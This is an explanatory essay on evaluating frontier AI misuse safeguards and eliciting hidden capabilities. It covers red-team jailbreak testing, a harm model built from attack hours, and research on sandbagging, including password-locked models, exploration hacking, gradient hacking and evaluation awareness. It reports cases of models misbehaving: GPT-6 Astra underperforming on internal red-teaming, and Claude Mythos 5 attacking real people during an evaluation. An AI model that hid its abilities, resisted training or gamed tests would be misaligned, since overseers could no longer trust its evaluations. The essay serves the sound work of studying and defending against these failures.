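The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from February 2025, offers a partial remedy. In the first of its five steps, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attacker and in which scenario. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and argues that all this meets the requirement. Outsiders can compare the final argument with the requirement if the developer publishes both.

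Evaluators still need a way to judge whether, for example, a filter that experts take seven hours to defeat is good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as the main unsolved problem and recommends a method that the institute's staff developed with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and others.

### From hours of attack to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of the threat. Each member of a red team tries to get the protected model to answer them. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. Each tester's results form a curve relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

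Most of the rules favour the attacker. Testers can start with the easiest requests, search the internet for known jailbreaks and buy them on the black market. They keep their accounts when they trip the monitoring system, because constant bans would leave them little time for testing. The developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban, estimated by having a separate team try to get around the identity checks. Testers earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back.

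The next step is to work out how much these delays reduce the harm. The attacker in this model is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who needs at least two weeks to have any chance of success. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a success, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people put in before they stop. The chance of success after time *t* is *p₀*(*t*) without the model, *p₁*(*t*) with the unprotected model and *p₂*(*t*) with the protected one. The expected harm in a year is then

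*R₀* = *aD* ∫ *p₀*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* without the model, and

*R₂* = *aD* ∫ *p₂*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* with the protected model.

(The paper prints *p₁* in the first formula, evidently by mistake.) The harm the product adds is *R₂* − *R₀*. Experts estimate most of these quantities, and capability evaluations inform *p₁*. The red team's results are needed for *p₂*. If an attacker could make *Q* requests a week to the unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) weeks, then

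*p₂*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p₁*(*r*/*Q*).

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress as before but makes it later, and some attackers will give up in the meantime.

Clymer and colleagues don't give values for most of these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an attacker with the unprotected model would make two useful requests per working day, and the red team needs an extra day to get each one past the safeguards. Each request then takes a day and a half instead of half a day, so the attacker's work takes three times as long. In twelve weeks with the protected model, the attacker achieves what would have taken four weeks without safeguards. In four weeks, the attacker achieves what would have taken about nine days, which is less than the two-week minimum.

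| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 36 weeks | 10% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

With five attempts a year and 1,000 expected deaths per success, expected deaths are 5 a year without the model, 205 with the unprotected model and 40 with the protected one. The model therefore adds 200 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 35 with them. If the developer has set its limit at 50, it can release only the protected version.

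The calculation also shows why elicitation is useful even after the developer has conceded that the model has the capability. If the unprotected model were twice as helpful as the tests suggested, the same safeguards would allow 75 extra deaths a year, and the release would be over the limit.

A universal jailbreak changes the results a good deal because the attacker has to find it only once and can then use it for every request. Suppose finding one takes 50 hours, or a week and a quarter of full-time work. When the developer repairs it, the attacker has to spend another 50 hours finding a new one. The next table assumes that the chance of success rises linearly between the values above, starting from zero at two weeks.

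| Safeguards | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 50 hours to find a jailbreak that keeps working | 168 |
| 50 hours to find each jailbreak, which then works for five working days | 55 |
| One extra day for every request | 35 |
| 50 hours to find each jailbreak, which then works for one working day | 2 |

A fifty-hour search for a universal jailbreak makes little difference to someone who has months to work. How quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks has a much larger effect, so a developer that reports only the time to the first universal jailbreak omits the most important figure for a long project.

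The last row depends on Clymer and colleagues' questionable assumption that an attacker benefits from only a fixed number of requests a day. If a single day of unrestricted access were enough to collect answers for the whole project, quick repair would achieve much less. The assumption is fairly safe for work that needs constant troubleshooting, because an attacker can't ask about problems that haven't come up yet, but it is weaker for work that mainly needs a good plan. Anthropic says it can't be confident that non-experts wouldn't get a useful plan from the model in a short time and carry it out alone.

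Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They think developers can choose cautious values to compensate, though caution at every step may raise false alarms. Small errors can also change the result a lot. In the first example, if real attackers needed half a day per request instead of the red team's full day, the product would add about 69 deaths a year instead of 35.

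The risk can also change after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the expected harm took three months to exceed the limit, because novices need time to make progress. A developer that always responds within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the model, would therefore be in time. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. Their example also covers only novices. The claim that nobody else gets dangerous help from the model rests on expert judgement, and the red team does not test that claim.

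### How long current safeguards last

In published tests, attacks on safeguards ranged from succeeding within minutes to failing after more than 70 hours. The table combines two tests of Anthropic's early filters from its safeguards report, an AISI comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 as reported by The Decoder, and the Trajectory Labs test of Fable 5.1 described earlier.

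| System and subject | Testers and effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early filters, invited test | 405 people invited, over 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak with answers close to the unprotected model's |
| Anthropic's early filters, public challenge on chemical weapons | 339 people who got past the first of eight questions | Four answered all eight, after at least 33 hours each and 50 on average |
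| Older leading system, biology | AISI expert, 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| Newer leading system, biology | AISI expert, over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | AISI researchers, 6 hours | Universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged |
| Claude Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

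The tests used different questions, testers and definitions of success, so the rows don't rank the systems. AISI's results show that safeguards can improve quickly. The newer of its two systems took about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat as the older one, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than an expert.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In February 2026, it reported an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, hours of expert labour are no longer a good measure of how difficult an attack is.

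Strong safeguards in one subject are also weak evidence of strong safeguards in another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies reported that defeating safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort the company has put into its defences. More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a test of graduate-level science explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A developer that has accepted that its model has two dangerous capabilities therefore needs to attack the safeguards for both.

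The quality of the answers that jailbreaks produce also matters. In Anthropic's public challenge, passing answers contained on average about 69% as much of the expected detail as the unprotected model's answers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many jailbreaks damage a model's abilities, though it admits that testers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. AISI's jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar unprotected model, but AISI points out that this doesn't establish that a novice could use the answers.

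### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that people can beat the safeguards, but a failed one shows only that these testers could not do it in the time they had.

Anthropic's public challenge shows how little it can mean when a red team fails to break the safeguards. Only four of the 339 people who passed the first question, or 1.2%, answered all eight. If a developer had hired 50 people like them, the chance that none would have succeeded is (1 − 4/339)⁵⁰, or about 55%, so the developer would probably have seen a clean result from a system that people could defeat. Even if 300 testers all fail, the true success rate could still be 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate that low is fairly reassuring if the threat model contains a few lone terrorists who share nothing, but much less so if thousands of hobbyists are trying to break the product and some will publish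 what they find.

Time limits weaken the evidence further. The 405 people in the invited test averaged about seven and a half hours each, for a total of 3,000 hours, while the successful attackers in the public challenge needed at least 33 hours. Some invited testers presumably worked much longer, but many can't have spent close to the time that a universal jailbreak seems to take.

Rewards affect how long good attackers keep trying. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculates as $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needs 50 hours. The expected reward is much lower for someone who will probably fail. A successful attacker may also get a better offer elsewhere. A novice with the maximum budget Clymer and colleagues assume could outbid Anthropic, but would have little left for the rest of the project. Anthropic monitors black markets for this reason and says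 it may raise its rewards if jailbreaks sell for more there.

Automated tests are cheaper, but they often replay attacks the developer already knows, while real attackers change their approach when something fails. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran about 10,000 such tests on its filters, which blocked 99.7% of them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Filters and account bans should make this harder, but the refusal rate doesn't measure their effect, so it is a poor substitute for an attack on the whole system.

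OpenAI also uses AI models as attackers. It tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then ran new rounds with its latest automated red-teamers. Such attackers can search for new weaknesses at low cost, but only if they perform at full ability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Developers can partly guard against this by first testing the automated attacker on a system with a known weakness. If it doesn't find that weakness, its failure to break the real product is little evidence that the safeguards work.

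Because some attacks will succeed, Anthropic's case for Opus 4 relied heavily on repairing the safeguards. When it trained a filter on variations of the attacks from the first half of its red-team data, the success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new filter also wrongly blocked 21.5% of harmless questions on a set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9%.

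Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available one day in five to ten, or less often. In the illustrative model above, an attacker who could use the product one day in five would cause about 11 additional deaths a year, and one who could use it one day in ten would get no help from it. This reasoning applies only to jailbreaks that Anthropic hears about. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that someone dangerous would find a universal jailbreak long before bounty hunters and hobbyists do, or would buy one that stayed secret, but a failed red-team attack is little evidence for or against this.

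Each repair also produces a system that nobody has attacked yet. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI's six-hour attack on GPT-5.5, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. AISI therefore could not say whether the new safeguards would last longer than the old ones had.

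## What if the model itself is holding back?

Evaluators usually assume that a model does its best once nothing makes it refuse. If it is sandbagging, a hundred skilled contractors may all elicit the same low score, and hiring more won't help.

An attacker who can only send prompts will probably run into the same obstacle, so the contractors' failure is still reassuring for that threat. It is much less reassuring if the model might use the hidden ability on its own after release, or stop hiding it once the situation no longer looks like a test. It is also less reassuring if attackers can fine-tune the model, since a little training may bring out an ability that prompts never revealed.

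The Redwood Research post on elicitation treats a model holding back as a separate problem. Joshua Clymer's "generalization-bounding elicitation" sets an upper limit on how dangerous a model could become if something in deployment unlocks behaviour it did not show in the test. The adversary used to set this limit is a modified version of the model.

Sandbagging could be caused by a developer or come from the model's own learned objectives, a distinction drawn in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). A dishonest developer might want to deceive auditors, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. Sandbagging could also happen by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*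 (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training a model to stop refusing might remove only its open refusals and leave it doing poor work instead.

### Can evaluators rule out sandbagging?

Clymer gives one argument for developers who only prompt a helpful-only model and another for developers who also train the model on the dangerous task. Prompting is more convenient because developers can use the same helpful-only model for every subject.

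To justify relying on prompts, the developer lists the habits that could make the model underperform and argues that helpful-only training removes most of them. One such habit is imitating people. A model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity may write what a person would say instead of working out how to do so. Clymer calls a habit "unconcentrated" if it would probably show up in helpful-only training too, as harm aversion would.

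A model could sandbag only on the few tasks that affect its release and work normally on everything else, including its helpful-only training. Prompting is therefore enough only if the developer can show that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely.

Clymer suggests first asking whether the model could think of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, at all. He imagines a warden who asks a prisoner to try to escape, to see how clever the prisoner is. Most people would see why the prisoner shouldn't try very hard. When he wrote the post, Clymer thought language models were at best barely capable of such reasoning and couldn't do targeted sandbagging, though he noted that nobody had investigated this rigorously. On that view, developers could rely on prompting.

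The developer can also check whether the model scores below the trend of earlier models, or fails easy questions while answering hard ones. A model that sandbags on a few tasks may leave a conspicuous gap, and one that sandbags on many is working against all the engineers who are trying to improve it. These constraints are weak for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as fooling internal detectors.

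Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested how well evaluators can spot such signs. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging. The red team "password-locked" two of the models by training each to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. One, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated a version with 8 billion on many tasks. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking puzzles. The red team also gave some of the five models odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to attract false suspicion.

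The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives the team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
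| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's verdict counted as correct if it gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%. By that standard, it got one model right before training and two afterwards. Before training, it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

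Cedar was sandbagging, but it made the mistakes that a weaker model makes, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Yew was a weak model, but the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. Prompting didn't reliably identify sandbagging either, because even unrelated prompts sometimes raised the honest models' scores. Detectors trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity flagged Cedar, but double negatives also set them off, and the blue team didn't trust them.

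If a model can imitate a weaker one, an unsuspicious pattern of scores is therefore weak evidence that it isn't holding back. Cedar had an advantage because people had trained it to do this. In an easier trial game, a model that the red team had trained on examples of underperforming on instruction sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative would have to work out for itself how to imitate a weaker model convincingly.

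### Recognising a test

The argument that models could not think of sandbagging has become much weaker. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) said that the rate at which models recognised tests rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model chooses to behave.

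*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 as 43%. The figures for three other recent Claude models are 32–36%. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 doesn't contradict AISI's higher one, because Anthropic counted only transcripts where evidence from inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a specific choice. Both figures come from tests of behaviour, so they may not apply to tests of ability.

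If a model sandbagged whenever it recognised a test, it could score far below its actual ability. Suppose it can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately fails each one it recognises as a test. It would score 28.5% if it recognised 43% of the tasks, and 2% if it recognised 96%.

But a model may recognise every test without sandbagging. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) lists what a model would need to resist training meant to bring out an ability. It would have to know that it is in training, tend to reason strategically, find a strategy that works, act on it consistently, and keep doing so while the training pushes against it.

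Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about their training. They did so more often when they learned this from their surroundings than from the system prompt. The models could already reason about such a plan, so the main obstacle to sandbagging was their inclination to act on it. A developer who wants to rely on prompting can therefore no longer assume that its model is unable to sandbag, and has to argue that it would not. This is harder to test, because a model that intended to sandbag would have a reason to hide it.

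To hide an ability in tests and use it later, a model also has to tell tests from real use. A high rate of recognising tests doesn't show that it can do this unless we also know how often it mistakes real use for a test. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the AISI cyber evaluation it was taking. In replications, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model's belief that it was in a simulation was wrong, and it didn't make the model underperform.

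A model that mistakes ordinary use for a test could still be dangerous. It could treat every situation as a test until it encountered one that no evaluator could have staged. Until then, it would seem incapable during months of ordinary use as well as in the evaluation.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested, and decreases when they add it. This suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested, but they might still show their full ability. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how such awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because the company has already measured how often the awareness occurs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong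 covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, or awareness of tests more common, than Anthropic believes.

The case of GPT-6 Astra, which Kovacs described as quietly holding back on internal red-teaming, is closer to actual sandbagging. It doesn't show that models deliberately fail tests of weapons knowledge, but Clymer's judgement about the models of his time is no longer a good reason to rely on prompting alone.

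### Training the model on the task

If a developer can't rule out sandbagging, Clymer's other argument requires it to train the model on the dangerous task. The evaluators train the model on some of their tasks and test it on the rest. They have to show that a model that sandbags on the test tasks would also sandbag on the training tasks, and that the training would remove this behaviour.

There is good reason to expect this to work, because the algorithm that updates a model's weights doesn't need the model's cooperation, even though the model has considerable control over what it writes. In *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Clymer describes this algorithm as fairly "dumb". It calculates which changes would make the right answer more likely, without going through the model's reasoning. Clymer adds that not sandbagging, like not refusing, is simple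 to learn, so a model may need only a few examples.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whose work Clymer discusses, compared the main methods in 2023 by what evaluators have to assume about the model:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Prompting the model | It isn't trying to manipulate the result |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | It doesn't avoid trying the strategies that training would reward ("exploration hacking") |
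| Supervised training on examples like those in the test | It can't manipulate how the training changes it ("gradient hacking") |

Supervised training gives the model correct examples to imitate, so the model can't prevent training from finding good behaviour, except perhaps by gradient hacking. For instance, it could arrange to fail badly whenever its goal changed, so that the training algorithm would avoid changing the goal. This would take detailed knowledge of how training affects the model's own reasoning, and Hubinger expected evaluations that use supervised training to remain reliable until models were well beyond human ability.

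Clymer is less confident in supervised training, mainly because of what he calls "boring failures". One is a shortage of tasks. He imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for the test. The model does badly on one of the test tasks, colluding with other AI systems. It may be sandbagging on that task alone, in which case training had no chance to correct it. If the tasks are split at random, a single sandbagged task ends up in the test set half the time. Two sandbagged tasks would both end up there in about 22% of splits, and three in about 8%. Adding unrelated tasks doesn't help much, because the training set needs tasks on which the model would also hold back.

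The developer may also want the two sets to differ. If they are too similar, the training may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. But the more they differ, the easier it is for a model to behave well in one and sandbag in the other. A model may even detect that it did not write the examples it is imitating. It could then copy them faithfully in training and return to sandbagging when it writes its own answers. Clymer passes on a suggestion to mix human and AI writing irregularly within each example, so that the model can't predict which comes next.

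The quality of the examples matters too, because a model that imitates a human expert may do worse than it would with its own methods. On one set of AI research tasks, for instance, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Reinforcement learning could find such methods, which is a reason to use it even though Hubinger considers it easier for a model to resist. People can partly make up for their limitations by spending a week on an example of a task an agent does in five minutes, but this may not be enough if the model is far better than they are.

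Finally, training may leave rare sandbagging in place. If a model deliberately fails one task in 200, correcting this raises its average score by at most half a percentage point. That gain is a weak training signal, even though the failed task could be the one that involves a dangerous capability.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024 to check whether training can recover a hidden ability. In their coding experiment, a model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion unless given the password. They also locked models on other tasks: mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. They then tried to restore the original performance without the password.

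On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject where the model held back also recovered hidden performance on others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject where the model had never held back did little to recover the rest.

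When the training examples came from an older, weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed well below its own full ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's for Claude 3, which relied partly on examples from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning for the case where they could recognise a correct answer but had no examples to give the model. This recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved the problems, so there were few correct answers to reward.

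*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several elicitation techniques on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and supervised training on the task. Methods that used training were generally more effective. The study also included models locked by "circuit breaking", which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen requests.

In the second part of their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tested supervised training on more carefully disguised models. The blue team trained every model except Yew repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a task. This raised Cedar's scores above those it achieved with the password. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak's hacking puzzles, so it missed Oak. A later test showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

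The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the improvement was a poor measure of how much Oak had been sandbagging. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is sandbagging, but it matters much less to an evaluator who only needs a cautious estimate of the model's ability, because they can use the higher score without knowing why the other was lower.

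Training on different tasks was less reliable. A single training example of answering science questions raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. But Oak did not sandbag on other tasks, and training it on them barely changed its score on the puzzles. Greenblatt and colleagues' result with subjects they had not locked fits this pattern, and both results support Clymer's concern about a model that holds back on only a few tasks.

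Training against refusals failed completely. It cut the models' refusals almost to zero, but their scores on most tasks fell. A helpful-only model may therefore still be sandbagging even if it never refuses. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had found that such training could recover hidden abilities, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

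### Models that resist reinforcement learning

The 2024 experiments left open whether a model could deliberately resist reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, to underperform using particular strategies, then tried to recover the hidden abilities with reinforcement learning.

In the algorithm they describe, the model makes several attempts at each question. The training strengthens or weakens attempt *i* according to its advantage,

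*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*,

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the average reward for the group, and *σ* is the spread. If every attempt gets the same reward, none is better than the average and the model has nothing to learn from. Suppose it makes 16 attempts per question. If each has a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed on 56% of questions. If the model keeps that chance down to 0.1%, only 1.6% of questions will produce a success that the training can reinforce.

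The effect of further training depended heavily on how the model had been taught to underperform. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, a model trained to pick wrong answers improved from 25% accuracy, the same as guessing, to above 50%. A model trained to pick the shortest answer didn't improve, because its attempts varied little and the further training had few better ones to reward.

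Jang and colleagues also made models that sandbagged only in apparent tests. One normally passed about 65% of its coding tests, but about 20% when the code mentioned software that AISI uses for evaluations. Reinforcement learning did not recover its ability, but did recover much of the ability of a version trained less to sandbag. Another model answered biology questions with a search tool. When a label marked the questions as an evaluation, it searched for vague or irrelevant information, and it got worse even though the training rewarded accuracy.

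Supervised training defeated both strategies. In the biology experiment, 10 training steps on good examples raised accuracy on the labelled questions from 80% to 98%. In the coding experiment, recovery took about 100 steps on examples from a smaller model. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that weak examples were not enough. Jang and colleagues kept only the smaller model's best work, which probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator may therefore not need an expert for every example, as long as someone can tell good work from bad.

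These results affect how to read OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, whose biology experiment Jang and colleagues imitated. In that study, Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning to estimate the worst an attacker could do with the model. There is no sign that gpt-oss resisted, and many of its failures had ordinary explanations. But a similar result for a more capable model would be more convincing if the evaluators also trained that model on good examples.

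### How realistic are these models?

Researchers made all of these models underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might be easier or harder to deal with. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why password-locked models may be easier to unlock than such a model. The lock can be a simple rule, while a real model's reasons for holding back might depend on its situation in complicated ways. The researchers also trained the model to do the task well when it saw the password, which may have kept the ability easy to recover. In an experiment with very small models, those that learned the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later.

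A real sandbagging model might also adapt. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it could do well on tasks with easily checked answers, where it suspects it is being trained, and continue to underperform elsewhere. Cedar and Oak, by contrast, had only learned to imitate a weaker model under certain conditions, and may not have understood that they were sandbagging.

In other respects, the artificial models may be too difficult to detect. Cedar's training settled in advance whether it would sandbag, on which tasks, and how it would make its errors convincing. A model that had to work these things out for itself might do so in its visible reasoning, where evaluators could read it. The models that Jang and colleagues trained did reason openly about underperforming. Another AI model could also tell them apart from models that were simply weak, even when given only their answers.

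Clymer argues that the cause of sandbagging shouldn't matter much, because training changes whatever behaviour leads to worse results. He thinks tests on a few different kinds of artificial sandbagging would largely confirm this. Experiments since then support his argument only for supervised training, which worked on both password-locked models and models that followed deliberate strategies. Reinforcement learning often unlocked the password-locked models but failed on the best-trained of the models that followed deliberate strategies.

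How the researchers produced the sandbagging also affects how well methods work when they act on the model's internals. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the sandbagging before the noise damaged the model's ability. This roughly doubled the scores of models that they had only instructed to underperform. On tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, their best score with noise was on average only 9% higher than without it, compared with 4% higher on tasks where they performed normally.

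Attention heads are small components of a model that pass information between parts of a text. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for heads whose connections to related heads weakened when a model was sandbagging. In four models instructed to underperform, switching off the most affected heads recovered some of the hidden ability. It lowered the models' accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when they were told to answer honestly. But the researchers found these heads by comparing each model's internal activity under honest and sandbagging instructions. If a model sandbagged without being told to, evaluators might not know when it was being honest, so they would have no reliable baseline for the comparison.

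Even a varied set of experiments can't fully settle the question. Researchers can hide only abilities they already know how to bring out, so they can't check whether training would reveal one that nobody has seen. Clymer also points out that a capable model might sandbag in the experiment itself, for example by hiding that it knows how to resist training.

### When good examples are hard to find

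Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models directly on the evaluation tasks, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is sensible where examples are available, because one or a few may be enough and the training also corrects ordinary underperformance. But reasoning models develop their own ways of working through a problem, and training them to imitate another model's examples may disrupt these, so evaluators should test the model before and after training and use the better result.

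Good demonstrations are harder to produce for longer tasks. Someone can write a good answer to a biology question in an afternoon, but an example of a week-long research project takes much more work. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge the result, but a model can resist it by exploration hacking, which means avoiding the actions that training would reinforce. To make this harder, Clymer suggests that people propose strategies and check that the model really tries them. If its work is suspiciously poor, they can write better actions for it to learn from.

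Evaluators can also train the model on mediocre examples first, then use reinforcement learning to improve on them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this combination often reached high performance in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The combination should work even on an uncooperative model, provided that the model can't tell which tasks people can demonstrate. A model that can tell may cooperate on those tasks and hold back on the rest.

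Open-ended work is the hardest case. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could direct a research programme may be unable to write a good example or judge the model's attempts. They would then have to train the model on tasks with clear answers and hope the improvement carries over, as it did for Cedar but not for Oak.

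## What can a safety case claim after each choice?

After testing, the developer has to turn the results into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that reviewers should presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. So besides reporting low scores, the developer has to explain why an attacker would do no better.

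Buhl and colleagues sketch a complete safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and scaffolds, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computation. Once the model improves beyond these allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

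### The inability argument step by step

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk, which corresponds to an inability argument. It is also safe if the robber is in jail, which corresponds to what they call a control argument, a close relative of the safeguards argument. Inability is the simpler argument when a developer can honestly make it, because an infant needs no guards.

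Clymer and colleagues set a high bar for inability. The system must be unable to cause a catastrophe even if someone published its weights and removed every restriction. The developer first asks a team to list the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm. (They call this a red team, but its job here is to find routes to harm, not to attack safeguards.) The developer then has to defend five claims:

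1. A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out the strategies on the list.
2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after evaluators fine-tune it to do them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks. This is the elicitation assumption.
4. The model will keep failing while it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
5. The team is competitive with users and with the AI system at finding ways to cause harm.

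Evaluators can directly observe only that the model fails after fine-tuning, meaning that *s* is below *T*. Under the elicitation assumption, they can treat *s* as a guide to *s\**, the best score that someone else could get. Elicitation also affects the last two claims, because attackers may have better scaffolds than the team, or get them later. Clymer and colleagues don't expect any team to find the best scaffold for a task. They want developers either to show a safety margin or to follow progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous.

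Fine-tuning can miss an ability if the examples are inadequate or the model resists. Clymer and colleagues add that training may fail to find the improvement, and they wrote in 2024 that researchers did not understand these conditions well. Later experiments with hidden abilities have partly clarified them, mostly for short tasks with good examples.

Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as strong in that developers can already make it and it can give high confidence, but as weak for very capable systems. A system that could automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The argument is therefore most convincing for the models that cause the least concern. Their example of a model with a comfortable margin is GPT-2, from 2019.

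### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the next skill level, that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

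| Claim to defend | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the known kinds of attack, and the developer will notice and respond to new kinds | Monitoring, and plans for revising the case and taking the system offline | Harm that comes too quickly, or commercial pressure not to withdraw a product |
| The chosen threats include the easiest ways to do serious harm | Research by outside experts | Methods of attack that governments keep secret |
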